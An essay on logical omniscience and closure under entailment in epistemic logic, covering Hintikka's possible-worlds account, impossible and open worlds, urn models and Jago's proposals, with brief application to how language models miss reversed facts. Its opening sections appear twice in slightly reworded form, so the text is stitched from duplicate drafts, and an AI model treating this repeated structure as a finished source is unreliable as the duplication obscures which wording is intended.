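# Logical omniscience and closure under entailment as standards for what language models believe

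## What is logical omniscience, and why does the standard logic of belief imply it?

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. Nobody has this property. A student can accept the axioms of geometry and have no opinion on whether some theorem follows from them, and most logical truths are far too long for anyone to read. Yet in the logic that philosophers, economists and computer scientists mostly use to describe belief, every believer is logically omniscient. This follows in a couple of lines from the logic's definition of belief, without any added assumption about how clever people are, and it has proved hard to remove.

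Modern epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, began with G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) recounts that Hintikka's book interpreted knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds. Language models provide new cases of an old problem, since a model can learn in training that A is B and then fail to answer when asked who B is. Whether such a model believes that B is A depends on what belief requires, and the standard logic sets about the most demanding standard possible.

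### Belief as truth in every world that remains

A possible world is a way things could be that is complete (it settles every question) and consistent (it never makes a sentence and its negation both true). An agent with limited information cannot tell which world is the actual one. In the encyclopedia's example, Zoe has good hearing but cannot see her yard. The yard may or may not contain a hen that always clucks, and may or may not contain a dog that never barks, which makes four possible worlds. Zoe hears clucking, so she rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she knows that there is a hen. Only one of them contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

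The definition of belief has the same form: an agent believes p if and only if p is true in every world that the agent has not ruled out. Knowledge also requires that the actual world be among those that remain, so nobody can know a falsehood, whereas a believer may have ruled out the actual world by mistake. The set of remaining worlds only represents the information the agent has, so an agent can rule out worlds without inspecting them one by one.

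The consequences follow from elementary set theory. Let D be the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out, and let T(p) be the set of worlds in which p is true. The agent believes p exactly when D is a subset of T(p), written D ⊆ T(p).

A logical truth such as "It is raining or it is not raining" is true in every possible world, so its T(p) is the set of all worlds, and D is a subset of that set whatever D is. The agent therefore believes every logical truth, including those a million symbols long, even if the agent has never learned anything.

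Closure under entailment is the principle that if an agent believes p, and p entails q, then the agent believes q. p entails q when q is true in every world where p is true, that is, when T(p) ⊆ T(q). If the agent believes p, then D ⊆ T(p). It follows that D ⊆ T(q), so the agent believes q.

Closure under equivalence is a weaker principle, on which an agent who believes p also believes whatever is logically equivalent to p. If p and q are equivalent, they are true in exactly the same worlds, so T(p) and T(q) are the same set, and if D lies inside one it lies inside the other. Although weaker, this principle matters for the reversal cases. Given what "north" and "south" mean, Oslo is north of Rome in exactly the worlds where Rome is south of Oslo. On the possible-worlds definition, the two sentences therefore express the same belief, and someone who believes the first does not have to infer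 the second.

In the standard logic, belief is closed under believed implication, which means that an agent who believes p and believes "if p then q" also believes q. The conditional can be an ordinary opinion, such as "if the light is on, somebody is home", rather than a logical truth. Both p and "if p then q" are true in every world in D. A world where both were true and q was false would be inconsistent, so q is also true in every world in D, and the agent therefore believes q.

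Closure under conjunction holds in both directions. An agent who believes "p and q" also believes p and believes q, because the conjunction entails each of them. An agent who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q", because if D lies inside both T(p) and T(q), it lies inside their overlap, which is T(p and q). The same reasoning extends to any number of beliefs, so the agent also believes a single sentence that joins everything it believes.

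Inconsistent beliefs cause a worse problem. If an agent believes both p and not-p, no world makes both true, so D is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the agent believes every proposition. Someone with one small contradiction in her beliefs about train times would therefore also believe every claim about chemistry. Logicians usually prevent this by requiring D to contain at least one world, but then an agent can never have contradictory beliefs.

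### A model with eight worlds

Let p be "Maria took the train", q be "Maria is in Lyon" and r be "Maria has her umbrella". Each sentence can be true or false, so there are eight possible worlds. The agent believes p and "if p then q", and has no other information.

| World | p | q | r | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | nothing |
| 2 | true | true | false | nothing |
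| 3 | true | false | true | belief in "if p then q" |
| 4 | true | false | false | belief in "if p then q" |
| 5 | false | true | true | belief in p |
| 6 | false | true | false | belief in p |
| 7 | false | false | true | belief in p |
| 8 | false | false | false | belief in p |

Belief in p removes the four worlds where Maria did not take the train. The conditional is false only where p is true and q is false, so believing it removes worlds 3 and 4. Worlds 1 and 2 remain, and q is true in both, so the agent believes that Maria is in Lyon. The agent holds this belief as soon as it believes p and the conditional, without having to infer it. The agent has no belief about the umbrella, because r is true in world 1 and false in world 2.

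Eight worlds make 2⁸ = 256 sets of worlds, and each set is one thing an agent could believe. The agent believes every set that contains both remaining worlds, and there are 2⁶ = 64 of those. So the agent's two stated beliefs give it 64 beliefs in total, each of which can be expressed by infinitely many sentences. Each additional atomic sentence doubles the number of rows in the table, so thirty atomic sentences give more than a billion rows. Nothing in the definition of belief depends on how much computation it takes to check them.

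### One problem or several

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats logical omniscience as a family of closure principles, some of which can hold while others fail. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven of them and writes that closure under entailment is the strongest and implies the rest. This isn't quite right as he states the principles, with a single premise at a time. Suppose that, in the example with eight worlds, the agent has two separate bodies of information. One rules out only worlds 5 to 8, and the other rules out only worlds 3 and 4. The agent believes a sentence exactly when at least one of these bodies leaves open only worlds where the sentence is true. It therefore believes every logical truth and everything that follows from any single belief. It also believes p, from the first body, and "if p then q", from the second. But it doesn't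 believe q, that Maria is in Lyon, because q is false in world 3, which the first body leaves open, and in world 7, which the second leaves open.

Philosophers call this arrangement fragmentation, and some think it describes real believers. It illustrates that drawing a consequence from one belief and combining two beliefs are different abilities. The encyclopedia's statement of logical omniscience covers both, because it includes consequences of any number of premises taken together.

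The same results follow from axioms, without reference to worlds. Epistemic logicians accept a rule, necessitation, by which the agent knows or believes every theorem of the logic. They also accept an axiom, K, which expresses closure under believed implication. If q follows from p, then "if p then q" is a theorem, so the agent believes it by necessitation. By K, an agent who believes p then also believes q.

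Logicians can add requirements to these systems, such as that whatever the agent knows is true, or that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it. Each such requirement corresponds to a condition on which worlds are left open at each world. K needs no such condition because it holds in every model of this kind, so changing which worlds the agent has ruled out never removes logical omniscience. The remaining options are to change what counts as a world, change the definition of belief, or interpret the result differently.

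Replacing all-or-nothing belief with degrees of confidence doesn't avoid the problem either, though it may seem a natural choice for systems that work with probabilities. Skovgaard-Olsen (2015), in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments*, discusses David Christensen's argument that the probability calculus is ordinary logic applied to graded belief. If p entails q, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of q as of p. It must also be equally confident of equivalent sentences and certain of logical truths. An agent can meet these conditions only by keeping track of all the logical relations between sentences.

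### What believers do, what they ought to do, and what they are committed to

"Believers believe all the consequences of their beliefs" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about logical omniscience slide between them.

Logical omniscience is false as a description of what people believe. Hintikka acknowledged this early in his book, noting that a person who knows that p may fail to see that q follows, particularly when both are complicated. Skovgaard-Olsen adds that psychologists have found that people perform poorly on logical tasks, and that people judge the same option differently under two equivalent descriptions, which is known as the framing effect. The framing effect seems to me more damaging.

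## What is logical omniscience, and why does the standard logic of belief imply it?

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. Nobody has this property. A student can accept the axioms of geometry and have no opinion on whether some theorem follows from them, and most logical truths are far too long for anyone to read. Yet in the logic that philosophers, economists and computer scientists mostly use to describe belief, every believer is logically omniscient. This follows in a couple of lines from the logic's definition of belief, without any added assumption about how clever people are, and it has proved hard to remove.

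Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its modern form began with G. H. von Wright in 1951 and with Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interpreted knowledge and belief using possible worlds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Language models provide new cases of the old problem of logical omniscience, since a model can learn in training that A is B and then fail to answer when asked who B is. Whether such a model believes that B is A depends on what belief requires, and the standard logic's requirement is about as demanding as possible.

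### Belief as truth in every world that remains

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. It settles every question and never makes both a sentence and its negation true. An agent with limited information cannot tell which world is actual. The encyclopedia's example is Zoe, who has good hearing but cannot see her yard. The yard may or may not contain a hen that always clucks, and may or may not contain a dog that never barks, which makes four worlds. Zoe hears clucking, so she rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she knows there is one. Only one of them contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

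Belief is defined in the same way. An agent believes p if and only if p is true in every world that the agent has not ruled out. A believer may have ruled out the actual world by mistake, but knowledge requires that the actual world be among those that remain, which is why nobody can know a falsehood. "Ruling out" is a technical term here. The set of remaining worlds represents the agent's information, and nobody inspects the worlds one by one.

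The consequences follow from elementary set theory once belief is put in set notation. Let D be the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out, and T(p) the set of worlds in which p is true. The agent believes p exactly when every world in D is also in T(p), written D ⊆ T(p).

A logical truth, such as "It is raining or it is not raining", is true in every possible world. So if p is a logical truth, T(p) is the set of all worlds, and D is a subset of it whatever D is. The agent therefore believes every logical truth, including the ones with a million symbols, even if the agent has never learned anything.

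Closure under entailment is the principle that if an agent believes p, and p entails q, then the agent believes q. If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is true, so T(p) ⊆ T(q). If the agent believes p, then D ⊆ T(p). It follows that D ⊆ T(q), so the agent believes q.

Closure under equivalence is a weaker principle, on which an agent who believes p also believes everything logically equivalent to p. If p and q are equivalent, they are true in exactly the same worlds, so T(p) and T(q) are the same set, and D lies inside both or neither. This weaker principle already applies to the reversal cases. Given what "north" and "south" mean, Oslo is north of Rome in exactly the worlds where Rome is south of Oslo. On the possible-worlds definition, the two sentences therefore express a single belief, and someone who believes the first does not have to infer the second.

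Closure under believed implication means that an agent who believes p and believes "if p then q" also believes q. The conditional can be an ordinary opinion, such as "if the light is on, somebody is home"; it need not be a logical truth. Because the agent believes both p and "if p then q", both are true in every world in D. Any world where both are true and q is false would be inconsistent, so q is also true in every world in D, and the agent believes q.

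Closure under conjunction holds in both directions. An agent who believes "p and q" also believes p and believes q, because "p and q" entails each of them. Conversely, if the agent believes p and believes q, then D lies inside both T(p) and T(q). It therefore lies inside their overlap, which is T(p and q), so the agent believes "p and q". By the same reasoning, the agent believes the conjunction of all its beliefs, however many it has.

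Inconsistent beliefs cause a worse problem. If an agent believes both p and not-p, D is empty, because no world makes both true. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the agent believes every proposition. Someone with one small contradiction in her beliefs about train times would therefore also believe that the moon is made of cheese. Logicians usually prevent this by requiring D to contain at least one world, but this also rules out agents with contradictory beliefs.

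### A model with eight worlds

Let p be "Maria took the train", q be "Maria is in Lyon" and r be "Maria has her umbrella". Each sentence can be true or false, so there are eight possible worlds. The agent believes p and believes "if p then q", and has no other information.

| World | p | q | r | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | nothing |
| 2 | true | true | false | nothing |
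| 3 | true | false | true | belief in "if p then q" |
| 4 | true | false | false | belief in "if p then q" |
| 5 | false | true | true | belief in p |
| 6 | false | true | false | belief in p |
| 7 | false | false | true | belief in p |
| 8 | false | false | false | belief in p |

Belief in p removes the four worlds where Maria did not take the train. Belief in the conditional removes worlds 3 and 4, because the conditional is false only where p is true and q is false. Worlds 1 and 2 remain, and q is true in both, so the agent believes that Maria is in Lyon. The agent has this belief as soon as it believes p and the conditional, without any reasoning step. The agent has no belief about the umbrella, because r is true in world 1 and false in world 2.

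Eight worlds form 2⁸ = 256 different sets, and each set is one thing an agent could believe. The agent believes every set that contains both remaining worlds, so its two stated beliefs give it 2⁶ = 64 beliefs in total, and infinitely many sentences express each one. Each additional atomic sentence doubles the table, so thirty atomic sentences give more than a billion rows, and nothing in the definition of belief accounts for the computation needed to check them.

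### One problem or several

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats logical omniscience as a family of closure principles, and an agent can satisfy some of them without satisfying others. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven and writes that closure under entailment is the strongest and implies the rest. This isn't quite right as he states the principles, with a single premise at a time, and the eight worlds provide a counterexample. Suppose the agent's information comes in two separate bodies. One rules out only worlds 5 to 8, and the other only worlds 3 and 4. Let the agent believe whatever is true in all the worlds the first body leaves open, or in all the worlds the second leaves open. This agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from any single belief. It also believes p (from the first body) and "if p then q" (from the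 second). But q is false in world 3, which the first body leaves open, and in world 7, which the second leaves open, so the agent doesn't believe q, that Maria is in Lyon.

Philosophers call this arrangement fragmentation, and some think it describes real believers. Either way, drawing a consequence from one belief is a different ability from putting two beliefs together. The encyclopedia's statement of logical omniscience covers both, because it applies to the consequences of any number of premises taken together.

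The same results can be derived from axioms, without using worlds. Epistemic logicians accept the rule of necessitation, by which the agent believes every theorem of the logic. They also accept axiom K, which formalizes closure under believed implication. If q follows from p, then "if p then q" is a theorem, so the agent believes it by necessitation. By K, an agent who believes p then also believes q.

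Logicians can add requirements to these systems, such as that whatever the agent knows is true, or that an agent who knows something knows that she knows it. Each such requirement corresponds to a condition on which worlds the agent has not ruled out at each world. K holds in every model of this kind without any such condition, so changing which worlds the agent has ruled out cannot remove logical omniscience. One has to change what counts as a world, change the definition of belief, or interpret the result differently.

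The problem remains if we replace all-or-nothing belief with degrees of confidence, as might seem natural for systems that deal in probabilities. Skovgaard-Olsen (2015), in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments*, discusses David Christensen's argument that the probability calculus is ordinary logic applied to graded belief. If p entails q, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of q as of p. It must also be equally confident of equivalent sentences and certain of logical truths. To meet these conditions in full, an agent would have to keep track of every logical relation among the things it has opinions about.

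### What believers do, what they ought to do, and what they are committed to

"Believers believe all the consequences of their beliefs" can be read as a description, a norm or a claim about commitment, and arguments about logical omniscience often shift between these readings.

Logical omniscience is false as a description of people. Hintikka granted early in his book that a person who knows that p may fail to see that q follows, particularly when both are complicated. Skovgaard-Olsen adds that psychologists have found that people perform poorly on logical tasks, and also cites the framing effect, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions of the same thing. The framing effect is the stronger objection because it is evidence against even closure under equivalence, which is a weaker requirement than closure under entailment.

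The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out objections, most of them from Gilbert Harman, to the norm that people *ought* to believe whatever their beliefs imply. Someone who believes p and "if p then q", and then notices that q is absurd, should often give up one of the premises instead of accepting q. Someone who believes that her socks are blue has no reason to spend effort believing that either her socks are blue or pigs can fly. The shortest proof of a theorem of arithmetic may be longer than the number of protons in the visible universe, and it is odd to blame anyone for not believing such a theorem.

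The preface paradox is harder to dismiss. An author has carefully researched every claim in her book and believes each one, but she also believes that the book contains at least one error, because other careful authors' books have. This seems reasonable, since if a book makes 100 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 per cent. But there is no possible world in which every claim is true and at least one is false, so no world is compatible with everything she believes, and the standard logic then implies that she believes every proposition.

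Weaker norms do better on some of these cases. One such norm forbids only believing the premises of a valid argument while *dis*believing its conclusion. It lets people drop a premise and doesn't require them to form beliefs about disjunctions involving pigs. The writer in the preface paradox still violates it. John MacFarlane, in a manuscript that Skovgaard-Olsen discusses, considered 36 possible principles linking logic to what people should believe, which suggests that the simple norm is far from the obvious choice.

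The claim about commitment is different again. Robert Brandom distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from them. In his example, anyone who claims that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia is also committed to Philadelphia's being east of Pittsburgh, whether or not they acknowledge it, and others may hold them to it. (Language models can miss this kind of converse.) Skovgaard-Olsen applies the idea to Gottlob Frege, who learned from a letter by Bertrand Russell that his axioms for set theory were inconsistent. Frege had not been irrational to believe the axioms, but he would have been irrational to carry on as before once he had read the letter.

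A single missed consequence refutes closure under entailment as a description of what a model believes. It doesn't refute closure as a norm, since people break norms all the time, and it doesn't change what the model is committed to. So "the model believes that B is A, because that follows from what it learned" may be a false report about the model's state or a harmless remark about what its answers commit it to, and the failed answer is evidence only about the model's state.

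Epistemologists also have a principle that they call closure, which is easy to confuse with these. In the popular version from John Hawthorne, which Alspector-Kelly discusses in *Epistemic Closure*, a person knows Q if she knows P, competently deduces Q from it and so comes to believe Q, and still knows P throughout. The principle assumes that she has made the deduction and believes Q, and the dispute is over whether that belief counts as knowledge. In Fred Dretske's example, a visitor sees a zebra at the zoo and infers that the animal is not a mule in a clever disguise. Dretske denied that she knows this, since a disguised mule would have looked the same to her. Hawthorne's principle covers only conclusions that a person has deduced, so one can accept it and still think that people miss most of the consequences of what they believe.

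### Why keep an idealisation that everybody knows to be false?

Robert Stalnaker, a leading defender of the possible-worlds account of belief, discussed the reasons for this idealisation in a 1991 paper, "The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I". A theorist may hope to isolate an underlying mechanism, as a physicist studies motion without friction and then adds the friction back. The idealisation may instead be a simplification that is false but harmless for the purpose at hand, or it may express a norm. The theorist may also have no better theory to use.

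How good these reasons are depends on what the idealisation is used for. Physicists who ignore friction have a theory of it they can add later, but there is no agreed theory of the corresponding limits on inference, and the dispute is about what that theory should be. Jago accepts that the idealisation is fine as a simplification for some purposes, but it is hopeless for others, most clearly cryptography. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, points out that encryption can be secure only because factoring the product of two very large primes takes too long. The factors follow logically from the product, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper who knew the product would already know them and could break the encryption. Treating the idealisation as a norm runs into Harman's objections.

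The remaining reason to keep the standard logic of belief is that we have nothing better, which is Thomason's own position. He says scientists keep theories with known limitations until a replacement turns up. He doesn't think one is close, and he wouldn't suggest the problem to a graduate student looking for a dissertation topic.

Stalnaker himself raised an objection that goes deeper than any list of missed theorems. A logically omniscient agent would have no use for deductive reasoning. To reason is to start from things one believes and arrive at something one did not believe before, and for this agent the second part never happens. The same goes for working out what to do, in so far as that means seeing what follows from one's aims and information. A theory of belief that assumes logical omniscience therefore distorts any situation in which somebody is thinking something through, and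 those are many of the situations in which one wants a theory of belief. (Stalnaker kept possible worlds all the same, and looked for a way to explain the failures within them.)

### What this means for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine this computation, and the weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. In-weights information is what the model learned in training. In-context information is what the prompt, the text the model is currently reading, supplies. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Latent inference is inference without written steps.

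None of these differences would matter for a logically omniscient agent. It would draw the same conclusions wherever a premise came from, and writing out steps would add nothing to what it already believed. With a language model, we have to check each time where the premise was and whether the model had room to write out steps.

Even putting a premise in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will reason coherently from it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how different forms of evidence affect models' confidence and answers. Confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence was true and relevant. Conflicting evidence led to inconsistent responses, and irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy. Irrelevant evidence would not change a coherent reasoner's confidence, so the models failed the graded version of the standard.

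Researchers already describe language models as having beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025), for example, refers in its subtitle to how deeply models believe implanted facts. "Belief" can provisionally mean a state that guides a system's answers and other behaviour. This definition leaves open whether the system is conscious and whether anything inside the network resembles a sentence.

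## How did Hintikka answer the objection that nobody believes all the consequences?

Hintikka gave two answers. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), he kept the logic as it was and reinterpreted its results. In "Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated" (1975), he changed the logic to allow that people may fail to rule out worlds that are not really possible. Logicians still debate the 1975 answer.

### Indefensible, but not contradictory

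Suppose that q follows from p, and someone says that she knows p but that, for all she knows, q is false. Hintikka agreed that her statements are consistent with each other, but claimed that she can't defend them. If somebody can show her, by an argument she is willing to accept, that q follows from what she says she knows, it would be irrational for her to keep saying that she doesn't know whether q is true. She would have reached q herself if she had followed the consequences of her knowledge far enough. Hintikka called such a combination of statements indefensible, and he took the rules of his logic to distinguish defensible combinations from indefensible ones.

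On this reading, closure under entailment concerns what an argument could bring a person to accept, whatever she believes now. A student who has never thought about a theorem is therefore not a counterexample, and neither is a language model that gives no answer to a reversed question, because they haven't seen the argument yet. However, this reading also means we can no longer use the logic to find out what either of them believes now.

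Hintikka's notion of indefensibility fits knowledge better than belief. If someone knows p, she can't be wrong about it, so once she sees that q follows, she can't reasonably reject q. But if she only believes p, she can give up p instead, as Harman pointed out. For belief, then, "indefensible" can only mean that she has to change her beliefs in some way.

Roderick Chisholm objected to Hintikka's word "indefensible". "She knows p but not q" may be true of a person who hasn't thought things through, and if anything deserves criticism it is her neglect, not the statement. Chisholm also noticed a more serious problem, which Jago works out in detail. If we take "an argument she would accept" literally, it doesn't match Hintikka's logic in either direction. Almost everybody accepts, with hardly any argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, but the logic doesn't imply that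 everybody knows this, because it isn't a truth of logic. The logic does imply that people know logical truths too long for anyone to read, and that an intuitionist (a logician who rejects some classical forms of proof) knows conclusions she could reach only by arguments she rejects.

Both mismatches disappear if we replace "an argument she would accept" with "a logical proof". But then someone who knows p counts as knowing q just because there is a proof of q from p, and nobody disputed that the proof exists. Max Hocutt, whom Jago quotes, concluded that epistemic logic understood this way isn't epistemic in any significant sense. This seems right as a criticism of using defensibility to justify the logic. It is still unreasonable to refuse to believe the conclusion of an argument one accepts, but that norm applies to people who have seen the argument and doesn't support closure for everybody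 else.

One might hope for a way out in the details of the 1962 book, because the "worlds" in it were not complete. Hintikka used model sets, which are sets of sentences that obey a few rules. A model set never contains both a sentence and its negation. If it contains "p and q" it contains both parts, and if it contains "p or q" it contains at least one of them. The set whose only member is "Maria took the train" qualifies, and it leaves open whether she has her umbrella. (Hintikka later called the philosophers' term "possible worlds" a symptom of "intellectual megalomania".)

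Incomplete descriptions don't solve the problem, though. In *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, a review of a book by Vincent Hendricks, Arló-Costa reconstructs Hintikka's models so that a partial description supports whatever is true in all the complete worlds that fit it. Axiom K, which expresses closure under believed implication, remains valid. Arló-Costa attributes this to the definition of knowledge as truth in every alternative. In 1975 Hintikka kept that definition but dropped the assumption that every alternative obeys the laws of logic.

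### Worlds that only look possible

The 1975 paper begins with four claims that cannot all be true. Hintikka stated them for knowledge, and for belief they become:

- A person believes p exactly when p is true in every world she has not ruled out.
- Some people believe p and don't believe q, although p logically implies q.
- A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every possible world.
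- Every world that a person has not ruled out is logically possible.

Hintikka rejected the view that the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, so deduction never produces new information. Someone who held that view could deny that people ever miss consequences. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hintikka, Jaakko (1929–)*, Hintikka developed a theory of "surface information" to support the thesis that logical inference is not tautological. Jago gives the example of the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from which mathematicians surely learned something.

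So Hintikka dropped the claim that every world a person leaves open is logically possible. Because people can't follow consequences forever, they may have to reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". Philosophers now call such options impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes them as outside the genuine possibilities.

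The Finnish logician Veikko Rantala gave the idea a simple and very general form. His models contain normal and non-normal worlds. In a normal world, the truth values of simple sentences determine those of compound ones in the usual way. In a non-normal world, the model assigns truth or falsity to each sentence separately, so "p and q" can be true where p is false. A person still believes whatever is true in every world they have not ruled out, but those worlds may now include non-normal ones. A sentence is valid when it is true in every normal world of every model, so non-normal worlds don't affect which sentences are logical truths.

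We add one non-normal world, world 9, to the eight worlds in which Maria may or may not have taken the train to Lyon. As before, p is "Maria took the train" and q is "Maria is in Lyon". Suppose world 1 is the actual world and the agent leaves open worlds 1, 2 and 9.

| Sentence | World 1 | World 2 | World 9 (non-normal) | Does the agent believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | true | yes |
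| if p then q | true | true | true | yes |
| p and (if p then q) | true | true | true | yes |
| q | true | true | false | no |
| not q | false | false | true | no |
| q or not q | true | true | false | no |

The agent believes p and believes "if p then q", but doesn't believe q, because q is false in world 9. So closure under believed implication fails. Closure under entailment also fails, since the agent believes the conjunction in the third row, which entails q. The agent also doesn't believe "q or not q", which is true in every normal world and is therefore a logical truth.

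Closure under equivalence is just as easy to break. Suppose that in world 9 "Oslo is north of Rome" is true and "Rome is south of Oslo" is false. These sentences expressed a single belief on the standard definition, but now they express two, and the agent has only one of them. World 9 doesn't explain why the agent missed the other, since we put it in the model because the agent missed it.

### Contradictions that take several steps to find

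Hintikka himself wanted to be more selective than to allow world 9. He wanted worlds "so subtly inconsistent" that even a competent logician wouldn't notice, and he found them in urn models, which Rantala had introduced in a 1975 paper. In *Possible Worlds*, a mailing-list message, Hazen describes Hintikka's paper as the companion that immediately follows Rantala's.

An urn model treats a sentence containing "everybody" or "somebody" as a game in which two players draw individuals from an urn. One player draws for "somebody" and tries to make the sentence true, while her opponent draws for "everybody" and tries to make it false. The sentence is true if she can win whatever her opponent does. In an ordinary world, every individual is in the urn at every draw. In the other urn models, some individuals disappear between draws and may come back later. The depth of a sentence is the largest number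 of "everybody"s and "somebody"s nested inside one another, which is also the largest number of draws the game can take.

Suppose there are only two people. Ann knows herself and Ben, and Ben knows only himself. Both are in the urn for the first two draws, but only Ben is in it for the third.

"Somebody knows everybody" has depth 2. It is true in this model, as it would be in an ordinary world, because Ann knows both people. "Everybody knows somebody who knows everybody" has depth 3. In an ordinary world with these acquaintances it would be false. The opponent would draw Ben, who knows only Ben, and would then draw Ann, whom Ben doesn't know. In the urn model Ann isn't available at the third draw, so the opponent can't do this and the sentence comes out true. But "Ben knows nobody who knows Ann" is also true in the model, and it takes only one draw. These two sentences contradict each other,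 and by Hintikka's measure a person has to consider three draws in a row to find this out. (The example is adapted from Jago, whose article is inconsistent about which person is missing at the third draw. It works only if the missing person is the one Ben doesn't know.)

A number d measures a person's logical ability. She can treat as possible any world in which the urn stays full for the first d draws, because through those draws the world behaves like an ordinary one. Someone with d = 2 can treat the world of Ann and Ben as possible, but someone with d = 3 rules it out. People with a higher d rule out more of the impossible worlds, so they believe more of the consequences of their beliefs.

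Jago shows that this idea covers too little, although it is attractive because it ties what a person misses to how hard it is to find. Evaluating a sentence without "everybody" or "somebody" requires no draws, so a changing urn makes no difference to it. So on this account, everyone believes every consequence of their beliefs that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if". Urn models can't represent someone who believes that Maria took the train, and that if she did she is in Lyon, but doesn't believe that she is in Lyon.

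Jago also doubts that d measures ability. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem of depth 10. If this shows that her d is at least 10, she must also know every unrelated result of depth 9 that follows from what she knows, including results she has never considered. If we give her a lower d to avoid this, the number no longer reflects what she has shown she can do. Reversals are also a problem for the measure, because the general rule that if one place is north of another, the second is south of the first has a depth of only 2. No value of d fits a reasoner that follows longer chains of quantifiers but misses reversals.

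### Contradictory worlds with some logic left in them

Perhaps impossible worlds can be less subtle than Hintikka's and more orderly than world 9. Max Cresswell, in his 1973 book *Logics and Languages*, suggested that words such as "and" and "not" merely have different meanings in these worlds, so nothing impossible happens there. A contradiction could then be true in the same harmless sense that "pigs fly" would be true if people called birds "pigs".

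Jago replies that this misidentifies what people don't know. First-year logic students know what "and" and "not" mean, and can tell a classical use of these words from a non-classical one. They could therefore rule out all of Cresswell's worlds, so on his account they would know every tautology, which they don't. Representing what they miss requires worlds where contradictions are true even though "and" and "not" have their ordinary meanings.

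Jago next considers worlds where p and not-p can both be true but "and", "or" and "not" otherwise follow their usual rules. Logics that tolerate such contradictions are paraconsistent. These worlds do break closure under believed implication. If we read "if p then q" as "not p, or q", it is true in any world where not-p is true, even if p is also true there and q isn't. Someone who leaves such a world open can believe p and the conditional without believing q.

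However, she still has to believe "q, or else both p and not p". In every world she leaves open, p and "not p, or q" are both true, so either q is true or not-p is true alongside p. Most people who believed this would see at once that q must be true, so it is implausible that everybody who fails to believe q believes it. More generally, people who leave open only worlds of this kind believe all the paraconsistent consequences of their beliefs, and nobody believes all of those either.

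Jago concludes that a defender of impossible worlds has to allow worlds that obey no rule of inference, which he calls open worlds, following Graham Priest. In his example, only p and "if p then q" are true in an open world, so the unwanted disjunction is not true there. He rejects even the rule that lets people add or remove a pair of negations, because a sentence could begin with more negation signs than there are electrons in the universe, and nobody could decide whether to believe it.

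### Does anything still constrain belief?

Because open worlds are this unrestricted, any set of sentences can be an agent's complete set of beliefs. For any such set, there is an open world where exactly those sentences are true. If that is the only world the agent considers possible, the agent believes those sentences and no others. An agent can therefore believe "p and q" without believing p, or believe a random list of sentences and nothing else that follows from them.

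So the logic no longer constrains what believers are like. The worlds also become unnecessary, because one open world for each agent is enough, and we could replace that world with a list of the sentences the agent accepts. We then lose Hintikka's picture of learning as ruling out possibilities. This is embarrassing for defenders of worlds, who often object that such lists merely represent knowledge and give little insight into it. Bjerring points out in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that it is easy to use worlds where "anything goes" to model agents who can't make the most elementary deductions, but much harder to model agents who have some logical competence and are still not omniscient.

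Defenders can reply that worlds still let us express principles such as "whoever knows something knows that she knows it" by putting conditions on which worlds people leave open. Jago is unconvinced, because we can impose the same principles directly on a list of sentences. People with limited minds probably don't satisfy those principles anyway.

He thinks a better reply is to put the constraint on which impossible worlds a person can leave open. In *Imagine the Possibilities*, Jago develops this into a formal model he calls a fan. The model starts from an open world and treats the sentences true in it as premises. Each step of reasoning leads to another world where one further conclusion is true and everything else is the same. A person can leave the original world open only if she could not reach an explicit contradiction with the time and memory she has.

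In world 9, p, "if p then q" and "not q" are all true. One step adds q, which contradicts "not q", so anyone who can manage a single step rules world 9 out. If a contradiction appears only after 255 steps, the world can still look possible to someone who stops after a hundred, but not to someone who completes all 255. This makes sense of Hintikka's phrase "only look possible". A list of the sentences a person accepts doesn't show what still looks possible to them. Logic doesn't determine how many steps to allow, so that number has to come from facts about the reasoner. If we instead require the worlds to obey the easy rules, repeated easy steps could bring back full closure.

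Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, instead limits belief by subject matter. He replaces worlds with states, which are parts of a situation that make particular sentences true. An agent's beliefs together have a content made up of these states, and the agent believes a sentence when its content is part of that total content. Someone who believes "p and q" therefore believes p, so the account still constrains belief. But someone who believes p need not believe "p or q", since q may introduce a new subject. In Jago's basic system, believing one sentence guarantees believing a second only if every simple sentence in the second also occurs in the first.

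The system also partly handles the example of Maria's train. It allows an agent to believe p and "not p, or q" without believing q. But it still requires that agent to believe "q, or else both p and not p", which Jago had found so implausible in his article on Hintikka and Cresswell. It also treats p and not-not-p as equivalent, which Jago had refused to do in that article.

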